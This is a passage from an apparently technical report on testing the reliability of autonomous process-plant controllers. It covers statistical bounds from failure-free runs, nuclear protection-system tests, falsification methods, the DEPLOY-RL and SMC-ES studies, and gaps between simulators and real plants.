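Direct evidence also counts against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Separate versions do help. Daniels and Tudor report a later calculation from the same experiment,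 in which voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average. But the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and if those failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them by a factor of nearly 500.

If a plant owner did the same with three language models from different companies, all three models would read the same summary of the plant and lack any information it left out. In Alhazmi's trials, two different models caused the three trips, all at the stripper. Three trips are weak evidence, but they look more like a shared difficulty than independent errors.

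### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine their earlier beliefs with the test results and answer the more natural question of how likely the system is to keep working.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the earlier belief with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which act like a count of failures and a number of hours already observed. After a further $t_0$ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

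$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}.$$

For someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, a version of this formula reduces to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run for 35 days without a failure has an even chance of running for another 35 without one, if there is no other evidence.

Stronger prior beliefs about a system's reliability give stronger conclusions, but those conclusions then depend mostly on the beliefs rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to end up believing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, and a thousand hours without failures raises it to 50%.

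A prior belief that strong needs its own evidence, which might come from the development method's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all $n$ attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next attempt will also succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten attempts, the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The formula applies only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Language models have hardly any operating history as plant operators.

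A good development record and a failure-free test together support a stronger claim than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be modest. If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure probability, Bayesian and classical calculations require nearly the same number of failure-free demands. For 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give 4,602 by the Bayesian calculation and 4,603 by the classical one.

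### Reactor protection systems

Statistical testing can still be useful. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and many safety functions have much less strict targets. The best-documented tests come from the nuclear industry.

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, uses software to shut down the reactor. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, it was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright describe what appears to be the same project without naming the station. The operating company had a simulator that could produce demands in realistic proportions and volunteered to run the test. The licence rested on qualitative arguments. The target could be this modest because a simple secondary system without software backed up the primary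 one.

The original target had been 1 in 10,000. As Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recounts, the experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported only 1 in 1,000, and a second look at the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. (One sentence in his paper seems to say that the station ran the 46,000 demands needed for the stricter claim. The figure of 5,000 fits the claim that was finally made.)

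A system has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 demands, half as often as the 1-in-1,000 target allows, has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 44,000 demands.

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes a more recent American test, with 10,000 cases, of a digital system that controls and protects an experimental cooling loop in a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers took the accident sequences from the plant's existing risk assessment and simulated the temperatures, pressures and flows that the system's sensors would report in each. They then fed these signals to the actual system and recorded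 whether it ordered a trip.

No test case triggered a software defect. If all 10,000 demands were met without failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 3 in 10,000. One apparent failure did not recur, and Chu and colleagues attributed it to the test equipment. They also attributed some early and late trips to inaccurate input and output modules. These explanations may well be right, but each is a judgement that affects the result. Counting the one apparent failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

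When EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment of a new reactor design, the UK EPR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still expected 50,000, according to its *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*. Completing that many tests without a failure would support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 10,000. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a lower probability for safety-critical software when Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. In the British approach, as a 2024 EDF Energy presentation describes it, statistical testing is one of several independent checks that accompany an assessment of how the manufacturer developed the product.

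Protection systems suit the method unusually well. They usually reset after a trip, so one demand has little influence on the next, and testers can easily tell whether they worked by checking that the reactor tripped when it should have. An autonomous controller, however, acts continuously, and each decision starts from the plant state left by the last one. Its successes are also harder to recognise, since a run can stay within every limit and still end with the wrong product, as happened in Alhazmi's grade-change scenario. Testers can divide its work into runs and define failure as a trip, but the resulting bound applies only to trips within runs of that length.

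### When simulated runs are cheap

Fast simulation has made long reliability tests more practical since 1993. A thousand years of testing is impractical on real equipment, but a simulated year may take very little time. Butler and Finelli allowed for this, calculating that a system that receives one input a day could reach their aircraft-level target in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. They considered such slow systems outside their subject, and warned that these systems usually take longer to process each input and that someone must also check each answer.

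A supervisory controller for a chemical plant is exactly such a slow system. Alhazmi's software called the language model at most 12 times in 48 simulated hours. The 34 years needed for a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 6,250 of his runs. At his reported cost per run, that comes to about $14,500 for the main model and about $450 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even the 3,400 years for 10⁻⁷ per hour would cost about $1.45 million or $45,000. (These estimates leave out the cost of running the simulator.)

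Testers could reduce the testing further by skipping the quiet periods. Suppose the owner of a hypothetical plant with ten upsets a year wants to show that the controller causes a trip less than once in 100,000 hours. If the controller can fail only during upsets, about 340 failure-free runs are enough, each starting with an upset drawn from the profile. But these runs would not reveal whether the controller sometimes disturbs a plant that is running normally, so testers also need some runs of the quiet periods.

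The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a similar development in the nuclear industry, where testing software on simulated hardware could allow huge numbers of tests to run at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the testing setup is trustworthy and recognises failures correctly. For an autonomous controller, the plant model and the operational profile are also in doubt.

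Some invented numbers show how quickly this doubt takes over. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the simulator and the profile are sound, in which case the tests show a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of cases they miss something important, and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability of failure is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}.$$

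Ten times as many failure-free runs would cut the first term to a tenth but lower the total only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. At that point, the money would be better spent on comparing the simulator with the plant.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the strongest reliability claim a piece of software can support depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They reject the view, often attributed to them, that no software can support a claim beyond some fixed number such as 10⁻⁴. The limit for plant controllers varies in the same way. If the process is well understood, the controller is slow and there are good records of past upsets, simulation could probably support a claim of one failure per 1,000 upsets. A claim of one per million would need more confidence in the simulator than anyone is likely to have.

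### When the controller changes

A count of failure-free runs applies only to the version of the controller that produced it. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the tests must also use the same hardware. The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise wants its tests run on the final version. Strictly speaking, Alhazmi created a new controller when he added one line to the summary the model reads.

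Teams usually change a system because it failed a test. Restarting the same test is then less cautious than it looks, because a poor system that is repeatedly patched and retested will eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the failure against the new version. Suppose the target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence, and the system fails on its 1,000th demand. The repaired system must then complete 5,635 demands without failure instead of 4,602. If the failure comes at the end of the first test, 2,033 more are enough, because the failure-free demands before it also count as evidence.

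This rule assumes that the repair has introduced no new fault. That is reasonable for a small correction in a program that engineers can read. It is much harder to defend for a neural network, because retraining can change a very large number of parameters at once and so alter the controller's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. If the simulator is fast, engineers should rerun all the old scenarios on the new version. But if they used those scenarios to guide the retraining, the new runs no longer count as random draws, and the team needs to draw new scenarios to support its reliability claim.

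Plant owners who buy access to a language model may not know when to restart the count, unless their contract fixes the version. If a controller keeps learning while it runs, its count under the strict rule includes only the runs since its latest update.

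## What a search for failures adds to random testing

Random testing is slow to find rare failures because most runs test conditions that the controller handles easily. Engineers can instead use falsification, an automated search for a run that breaks a requirement, in which an optimizer chooses each disturbance based on the results of earlier runs. This search can find in a few dozen runs a failure that thousands of random runs miss. But its runs can't be used to estimate how often the controller would fail in service, because the optimizer chose them to be difficult. Two recent methods, DEPLOY-RL and SMC-ES, add random runs to a search to get a statistical guarantee as well.

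### Scoring a run by its distance from failure

Falsification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the controlled plant must always or never do. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time. Its main operators are $G$ ("at every moment in this interval") and $F$ ("at some moment in this interval"). The pressure limit on the Tennessee Eastman reactor, over a 48-hour run, becomes

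$$G_{[0,48]}\,(p \le 3000),$$

with the pressure $p$ in kPa and the time in hours.

A run either keeps this rule or breaks it, but an optimizer also needs to know how close the run came. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard way to turn a formula and a run into a single score, the robustness $\rho$. A simple comparison scores its margin, which here is $3000 - p(t)$. $G$ takes the smallest margin in its interval, $F$ takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. The score for the pressure limit is therefore

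$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 48}\,(3000 - p(t)) = 3000 - \max_{0 \le t \le 48} p(t).$$

A positive score means that the run kept the rule, and a negative score means that it broke it.

Engineers can also nest the operators. The formula $G_{[0,47.5]}\,F_{[0,0.5]}\,(p \le 2900)$ requires the pressure to be at or below 2,900 kPa at some point in every half hour, so it allows peaks above that limit only if they last less than half an hour. $F$ takes the lowest pressure in the half hour after each starting moment, and $G$ then takes the highest of those values.

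A disturbance is a curve over time, with too many possible shapes to search directly, so engineers describe it with a few numbers and search over those. In the following invented example, a shift in feed composition is described only by its size (as a percentage of the largest shift allowed) and its starting time.

| Run | Size of shift | Starts at hour | Peak pressure, kPa | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
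| 1 | 40% | 30 | 2,790 | 210 |
| 2 | 80% | 30 | 2,880 | 120 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 | 2,955 | 45 |
| 4 | 95% | 8 | 3,012 | −12 |

Doubling the shift cut the margin by 90 kPa, so the optimizer kept the larger size and tried an earlier start. This cut the margin further because the surplus gas had longer to accumulate. The optimizer then tried an even larger shift with an even earlier start and found a violation. The first three runs all satisfied the rule, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

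Real searches are harder because the score depends on a single worst moment, which can jump from one part of the run to another, and the optimizer can get stuck where every small change raises the score. Differences in units can also skew the search. If a rule combines the reactor pressure with the liquid volume in the stripper, the pressure margin might be 200 kPa while the volume margin can never exceed 8 cubic metres. The combined score is the smaller number, so the optimizer will reduce the volume margin and not the pressure margin unless someone rescales the two.

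### What random runs miss

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that search for failures, uses a simulated car as one of its tests. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and ten numbers describe how the driver moves the throttle and brake. Each tool gets ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each. Uniform random sampling found no violation in any of its ten attempts, although holding the throttle fully open causes one. The best tool in the 2025 competition needed about five runs on average to find a violation.

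By the zero-failure bound, 15,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 5,000. That is probably correct for a driver who moves the pedals at random. Random inputs rarely include full throttle, because it occupies a tiny part of the ten-dimensional input space, but real drivers use it often.

The competition also includes a piece of plant equipment, a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. Random sampling again found no violations, while the best tool found one in all ten attempts, after about 45 runs on average. In the results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare, random sampling found no violations of 6 of the 21 requirements, but for each of the 21, at least one tool found a violation in all ten attempts.

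Their own tool uses a language model as the optimizer and gives it the names of the inputs and outputs. The model can use general knowledge of what a throttle does to suggest full throttle before the first run. On six requirements, the tool needed only one run per attempt, and it came first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements. The benchmarks are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. The tool found no failures in any attempt on four requirements, including the one for the condenser, but it had only 100 runs per attempt.

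### Found violations and empty searches

A violation found by a search is as conclusive about the modelled plant as GLM-5.2's trips were in Alhazmi's trials, if the disturbance is within the ranges engineers consider possible. Checking that the real plant would respond the same way is especially important after a search, because an optimizer tends to select conditions where the simulator overestimates the pressure.

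A search that finds no failure does not support a comparable conclusion. Ten searches with the language model found no failure in the condenser's neural controller, but another tool proved that it was unsafe. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) shows that results can also depend on chance when only one tool is used. It reports 30 searches per controller, each of up to 300 runs, on a condenser whose pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 in a five-second window. With a conventional PID controller, every search found a violation, in 0.2 seconds on average. With four learned controllers, between 24 and 29 of the 30 searches found one, and they took one to one and a half minutes. For the controller whose violation was found in only 24 searches, a single search had a one-in-five chance of missing it.

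Across three systems, the searches found violations of 7 of 8 requirements with conventional controllers and 5 with learned ones. (The paper's results table gives 8 and 6.) Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that existing methods are less effective on learned controllers. They may be right, but the numbers would be the same if the learned controllers violated the requirements under fewer disturbances. Where no search found a violation, the results can't show whether the controller was good or the search was poor.

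In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) regard this as the main reason engineers can't use falsification in certification. Their method divides the space of disturbances into regions and fits a statistical model of the score in each. It keeps dividing a region until the model predicts with high confidence that the scores there are all positive or all negative. It then estimates the share of the space in which the controller fails. This share is measured by volume, with every disturbance counted equally, so it would be close to zero for the car. The method also assumes that the same disturbance always produces the same score, which would not hold for Alhazmi's language models.

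### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a verdict

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) aims to help plant owners decide whether to put a trained controller into service. Its controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error on a simulator. Each run starts with a score of 1 and loses points for breaking limits, for bad worst-case outcomes and for slow recovery. A run fails if its score drops below 0.8, and a controller counts as unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail under an assumed mix of 70% ordinary and 30% stressful conditions.

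The method begins with a boundary search. A falsification tool looks for the lowest score, whereas this search looks for conditions where the score is close to 0.8, because they separate what the controller can handle from what it can't. A statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ for each untested condition $x$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. The next run uses the condition with the highest value of

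$$-\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are common in the assumed mix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the last two terms. The search therefore favours conditions that are near the boundary, poorly explored and likely to occur.

A small neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. To check how far these predictions can be trusted, the researchers use a separate calibration set of about 500 other controllers. They run each one on at least 500 fresh scenarios drawn at random from the assumed mix and label the controller safe or unsafe. They can't reuse the boundary-search runs because those contain far too many difficult conditions. The error is $1 - \hat p$ for an unsafe controller and zero for a safe one. With 500 controllers, the safety margin $q$ is the 451st smallest error,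 so about 10% of the errors lie above it.

A new controller then gets one of three verdicts:

- deploy, if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$
- do not deploy, if $\hat p > 0.05$
- abstain, in all other cases, and leave a conventional PID or MPC controller in charge

Since $\hat p$ can't be negative, the rule approves nothing at all unless $q$ is at most 0.05. For that, no more than 49 of the 500 calibration controllers may be unsafe with a predicted risk below 95%. The network must therefore recognise most bad controllers with near certainty. (The researchers compare $\hat p$ both with a failure rate and with a yes-or-no label, so it is hard to tell which of the two it estimates.)

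### The reported tests

Jang and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a digital twin (a model kept in step with data from the real plant) of a papermaking line. On average across the two, 4.4% of the controllers that the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method in the main comparison. Jang's method gave a definite verdict, deploy or do not deploy, for 88.6% of controllers. Its boundary search took about 152 simulated runs per controller, which the researchers compare with 280 to 320 for other methods.

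A closer competitor, which uses the same kind of boundary search without the preference for likely conditions, appears only in a second table. It needed 185 runs. When the researchers adjusted all methods to reach a verdict equally often, the competitor's rate of false approvals was 7.2% and their own method's was 4.8%, a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

The 152 runs also exclude the calibration, which takes 250,000 runs (500 for each of the 500 controllers labelled). Under the study's definition, 500 random scenarios are enough to determine whether a new controller is unsafe, so the boundary search saves about 350 runs per controller. It would have to test more than 700 new controllers to save as many runs as the calibration uses (this calculation is not in the study).

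For a single controller, plain random testing may need even fewer runs. If the controller completes 59 runs from the assumed mix without failing, the zero-failure bound puts its failure probability below 5%, at 95% confidence. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has only a 55% chance of passing this test, so a practical version would allow a few failures and need more runs. But the result would apply to the controller the owner wants to use.

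### What the 10% bound covers

The theorem behind DEPLOY-RL guarantees at most a 10% chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved. This bound is an average over controllers, and it can hold even when approval is no evidence of safety. Suppose the rule examines 1,000 controllers and approves 100, all of them unsafe. Then 10% of the controllers are both unsafe and approved, which satisfies the bound. If fewer than 10% of the controllers were unsafe, approving all 1,000 would also satisfy it.

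An owner would rather know what share of the approved controllers are unsafe. The reported 4.4% is that share among the test controllers, but the theorem does not guarantee it for others. At most 88.6% of the test controllers were approved, so at most 3.9% were both approved and unsafe, which is well within the bound.

The average also requires the new controller to be exchangeable with the calibration controllers, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Jang and colleagues produced the calibration controllers by training with 18 settings and 28 random seeds. Most companies would train many controllers and submit the best one, which breaks this assumption. Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate the guarantee.

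"Unsafe" also has a narrow meaning here. The 5% allowance covers the whole mix, so a controller that handles every ordinary scenario can fail one in six stressful scenarios and still count as safe. Because the score is a weighted sum, a run can briefly break a hard constraint and still pass. In the papermaking tests, the "safety" limits were a sheet weight within 2% of its target and moisture within 1.5%. A sheet outside those limits is a quality problem, so an owner can learn little from it about pressure in a reactor.

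The guarantee also depends on the assumed mix of conditions. When the researchers changed the actual mix by 10% from the assumed one, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 7.2%. With a 30% change, it rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% if they kept recalibrating. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes this as a general weakness of probabilistic guarantees, which depend on assumed input distributions and can miss rare events. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and recommend checking the digital twin against the plant and running the controller in the background before it takes control.

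### Statistical model checking

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) provides a guarantee for one particular controller. It uses statistical model checking, in which software draws random scenarios from a stated distribution, simulates each one and checks it against a specification. If all of a large enough number of runs pass, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. This is the zero-failure bound applied to a formal specification. The paper sets both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1%, which requires 459 runs without a violation.

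Their method combines this check with training. An optimizer first adjusts a neural network until it satisfies the specification on a small set of scenarios. The checker then tries the network on fresh random scenarios. If it finds violations, the method adds those scenarios to the training set and runs the optimizer again. Otherwise, it returns the network with its certificate. Only the fresh runs count as evidence about the controller, because the counterexamples were used to train it.

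Retesting after each repair weakens such a certificate, and any other count of failure-free runs. If each check has a 1% chance of passing a bad controller, the chance that at least one of ten checks does so could be nearly 10%. The effect is probably negligible for the results of Curcio and colleagues, who report well over 1,000 failure-free runs. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass 1,000 runs in a row about once in 23,000 tries.

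They tested the method on simulated robots that have to walk or run without falling, in some cases under a speed limit, and every controller they report passed the check. They also checked 25 published controllers for the same kind of task, for safety alone, and 19 failed, so a good average score in training is weak evidence of reliability. The certificate for the hardest robot took 16.6 hours to compute on up to 1,000 processors, while conventional training takes 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

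The researchers overstate their result when they write that their controller "guarantees that the Humanoid agent never falls regardless of its initial state". The certificate allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios, and there is a 1% chance that even this bound is wrong. It applies to a robot simulator with an assumed distribution of starting positions and, in some tests, 1% noise on sensors and motors. The researchers have not tested the method on a process plant, and they leave transfer to real hardware for later work.

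| | Falsification | DEPLOY-RL | SMC-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | This disturbance makes the modelled plant break the requirement | The chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10% | With 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios break the requirement |
| Applies to | One controller | An average over controllers trained in the same way | One controller |
| If no run fails | No conclusion | The verdict still depends on the calibration set | The certificate holds, if there were enough random runs |
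| Assumed conditions | Permitted ranges only | Ranges and how often each condition occurs | Ranges and how often each condition occurs |
| Valid for | The simulator | The simulator | The simulator |

None of these studies tested a language model as the controller. A certificate like the one for SMC-ES would be affordable for Alhazmi's system, since at his reported prices the 459 runs would cost about $1,065 with the main model or $32 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He would, however, have to draw the scenarios at random from an assumed mix instead of choosing 13. The 250,000 calibration runs for DEPLOY-RL would cost about $580,000 with the main model, and there are no 500 interchangeable language models to calibrate on. Falsification would work, but the same disturbance can produce a different score each time, so the optimizer may follow a chance result instead of a real weakness. Engineers would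 need to repeat the promising runs and store the model's answers so that they can replay any violation they find.

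## How a simulator differs from the plant it stands for

The failure counts and certificates described so far are valid for simulated plants. They carry over to a real plant only if it responds to the same actions and disturbances in nearly the same way. The difference between the two responses is the simulator-plant gap. Measurements from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, give some idea of the gap's size. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that estimates the reactor's power from its control-rod positions and other readings. Over two cycles from zero to 65% power and back, the estimate differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average.

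An error of that size may not matter to an operator who wants a rough forecast, but it matters a good deal near a limit. Purely for scale, the average peak pressure in Alhazmi's safety-gap runs was 226 kPa below the trip, and 9.2% of that peak is 255 kPa.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the gap between a simulator and its plant comes from inaccurate parameters in correct equations. Theos and colleagues attribute most of their 9.2% discrepancy to possible errors in the curves that relate each rod's position to its effect on the chain reaction, and to errors that one part of the twin passes on to the next. They measured such a curve for an extra rod by moving it in small steps and recording the neutron count. Above 30 cm, each step changed the count so little that the detector's uncertainty made up a larger share of the result. A parameter can therefore be much less certain in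 some parts of its range than in others.

Other differences come from physics the simulator leaves out, often to save computing time. The twin has to keep up with reactor readings that update every second, but a detailed simulation of the neutrons took about two hours, and one of the heat and water flow took 8.6 hours. For fast changes, the twin therefore uses equations that treat the whole core as a single point. Similarly, a simulator that assumes a chemical reactor is perfectly mixed can't produce a local hot spot, whatever the controller does.

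Equipment also changes after engineers fit the model. Heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity, and a repaired valve may respond differently. Theos and colleagues conclude that checking a model offline is not enough, because a model trained on old or synthetic data becomes unreliable once the plant operates outside the conditions those data cover.

Sensors and valves also introduce faults. The ultrasonic sensor that measured the extra rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave occasional false readings until the team moved the sensor and filtered its signal. A simulator written beforehand would probably not have included those reflections. A steady error is harder to notice than occasional false readings. According to the encyclopedia article *Purdue University Reactor Number One*, the US nuclear regulator cited Purdue in 2021 because PUR-1 had run above 12 kW,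 beyond its licensed power, several times after mistakes in calibrating its instruments. A digital twin updated from those instruments would have copied the error and agreed with the incorrect readings.

A simulator also leaves out disturbances that nobody thought to list. Alhazmi used only the disturbances built into the Tennessee Eastman program and added no artificial sensor or valve faults, although "sensor fault" is one of the diagnoses his models can choose. Better measurements can correct a wrong parameter, but they can't supply a scenario nobody has thought of, such as cleaning fluid left in a feed line.

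### How fast a small error grows

A standard result from the theory of differential equations limits how far the simulator and the plant can drift apart. Suppose that both start in the same state, with the same controller and the same disturbances. Let $f_m(x)$ be the rate of change in the model at state $x$, and $f_p(x)$ the rate in the plant, both with the controller connected. The result needs two numbers. The first, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the two rates in any one state:

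$$|f_p(x) - f_m(x)| \le \delta.$$

The second is the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the model's rate can change when the state changes:

$$|f_m(x) - f_m(x')| \le L\,|x - x'| \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Let $D(t)$ be the distance between the two trajectories after time $t$. It can grow for two reasons. The rates differ by up to $\delta$ even in the same state, and once the trajectories have separated, the different states add up to $L$ times the distance. So $D$ grows at a rate of at most $\delta + L D$. Starting from zero, this gives

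$$D(t) \le \frac{\delta}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

In an invented example, pressure is the only state variable, the rates differ by at most 2 kPa per hour, and $L$ is 0.5 per hour. The middle column of the table gives the bound.

| Hours | General bound, kPa | Bound with stabilising feedback, kPa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 76 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 356 | 4.0 |

With these values, the bound would reach the 226 kPa margin in Alhazmi's runs after about eight hours. For a 48-hour run, it would be roughly 10¹¹ kPa, which is too large to be informative.

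The bound is often far too pessimistic, because $L$ measures only how strongly the rate depends on the state. It ignores whether that dependence pushes trajectories apart or pulls them together. A good feedback loop pulls them together. If the plant's pressure is higher than the model's, the controller opens a valve further in the plant, and the difference shrinks. Suppose the controlled model reduces any difference between two trajectories at a rate of at least $\lambda$. Then

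$$D(t) \le \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right),$$

which never exceeds $\delta/\lambda$. The last column of the table uses a $\lambda$ of 0.5 per hour, so the same model error never moves the pressure by more than 4 kPa. This is why ordinary control loops work tolerably well on plants whose models are crude, and why a simulator with noticeable errors can still be useful.

To hold the plant's pressure at the simulated value, however, a control loop may have to move a valve to 95% of its travel where the simulator needed 70%. An engineer who looks only at the pressure would conclude that the simulator is accurate. At the next disturbance the valve reaches the end of its travel, the loop can no longer pull the trajectories together, and the smaller bound stops applying. Severe upsets matter most and are the most likely to use up a valve's travel, so the smaller bounds in the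 table are least dependable for them.

Both bounds also require a value for $\delta$, and nobody can measure the difference in rates at states the plant has never visited. In practice, the formula is more useful for showing what an engineer would have to know than for certifying a simulator.

### Safe predictions before a trip

In Alhazmi's study, the checker used a second simulator that differed slightly from the simulated plant it stood for. Both apparently used the same equations, but the second simulator held the disturbance constant at its last estimated value.

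In the two GLM-5.2 runs that ended in a trip, the second simulator had predicted that some actions were safe, but those actions later contributed to the trip. The missing disturbance was probably only part of the reason, because the checker also examined actions one at a time. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

The language model had some warning that the predictions were off, because its summary of the plant showed how the measured path compared with the predicted one and whether its earlier actions had worked as expected. Alhazmi calls this kind of misprediction normal for an operator's simulator and expects it to persist in a real plant. There, wrong parameters, missing physics and worn equipment would cause errors in addition to those from the unknown disturbance.

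### When training and testing share an error

A controller that learns by trial and error on a simulator keeps whatever actions score well there. If the simulator overestimates the cooling at high production, the controller can learn to run the reactor harder than the real cooling allows. It then passes a test on the same simulator because the test includes the same error.

Simulator error becomes a bigger problem the harder developers optimise. As an invented example, suppose a team has 1,000 candidate controllers that would all produce the same peak pressure in the real plant, 2,850 kPa, and the simulator's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 kPa. The controller with the lowest simulated peak will show about 2,785 kPa, because the team has in effect selected the one whose peak the simulator underestimates most. A second test would show 2,785 kPa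 again, because the error is part of the simulator and doesn't vary between tests as measurement noise would.

Testing a controller on new scenarios doesn't correct for the simulator's errors if the same simulator generates them. The fresh random runs in SMC-ES, for example, guard against a controller that has merely learned its training scenarios, but they contain the same simulator errors as the training runs.

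The PUR-1 project shows how much results can differ between tests against a simulator and tests against measurements. Theos and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,500 simulations to estimate the neutron flux throughout the core. The network does not control anything. Its average error was 3.62% against the simulator and 17.81% against measurements. Part of the increase arose because the team measured at the edge of the core, and the network also had some of its largest errors against the simulator near the edges. The detailed simulation was itself off by 6.75% on average at the measured positions. Even so, anyone who saw only the simulator result would have greatly overestimated the network's accuracy.

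Researchers working on autonomous reactors often have no real plant to compare their simulator with. UNM-ISNPS (2026), a report from the University of New Mexico's space and nuclear power institute, describes neural-network controllers for what it calls a digital twin of the VSLLIM microreactor, which has been designed but not built. A demonstration on such a twin can show that the controller works on the reactor as the designers' equations describe it, but an error in those equations would stay hidden until someone built the reactor.

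Developers can partly address these differences by varying the simulator's parameters during training and by testing on a second simulator written by another team. Varying the parameters means that a controller that depends on one exact value scores badly, but it protects only against errors in the parameters varied, and only within the chosen range. Testing on a second simulator is much better than rerunning the first, although the two teams may well use the same reaction data and textbook simplifications. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and there is no reason to expect simulators to be different.

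### How engineers validate a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers compare its predictions with measurements that they did not use to build it. The PUR-1 team did this for each part of the twin before testing the whole. For the neutron simulation, they placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core. Gold becomes radioactive as it absorbs neutrons, so the activity of each foil gives the neutron flux at its position. The average error was 6.75% across all positions but 2.89% at those with medium and high flux, so the simulation was much less accurate where there were few neutrons.

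The heat-flow model was even more accurate, with an average error of 1.37% in the pool temperature over five hours. But the comparison used only 153 of the model's 18,901 points, all near the surface of the pool. The fuel, whose temperature matters more for safety, is several metres further down. Good agreement at the surface is some evidence that the heat balance is right, but much weaker evidence that the model is accurate for the hottest fuel plate.

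The American standard ANSI/ANS-3.5 covers the simulators used to train and examine nuclear plant operators. In steady operation, the simulator's readings must match the plant's within set percentages. The criteria are looser for upsets and malfunctions, for which plant data may not exist. Readings must move in the expected direction and obey the laws of physics, and the simulator must produce the same alarms and automatic actions as the plant would. If engineers have no measurements, they may compare the simulator with detailed calculations or expert judgement.

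These requirements are sensible for training people, who need to recognise an accident and practise the response, but they are weaker as evidence for a controller. If a simulated pressure correctly rises, but by 100 kPa too little, an operator may still learn everything necessary, yet a controller that runs close to the limit may look safe because of the error.

Transport engineers face a similar question when they want simulated tests to count towards certification. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, accept that developers have to show that the simulator is a trustworthy replica of both the equipment and its surroundings. Their plan for trains, cars and aircraft moves most system tests into simulation but keeps some on the real equipment.

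### Why normal data say little about accidents

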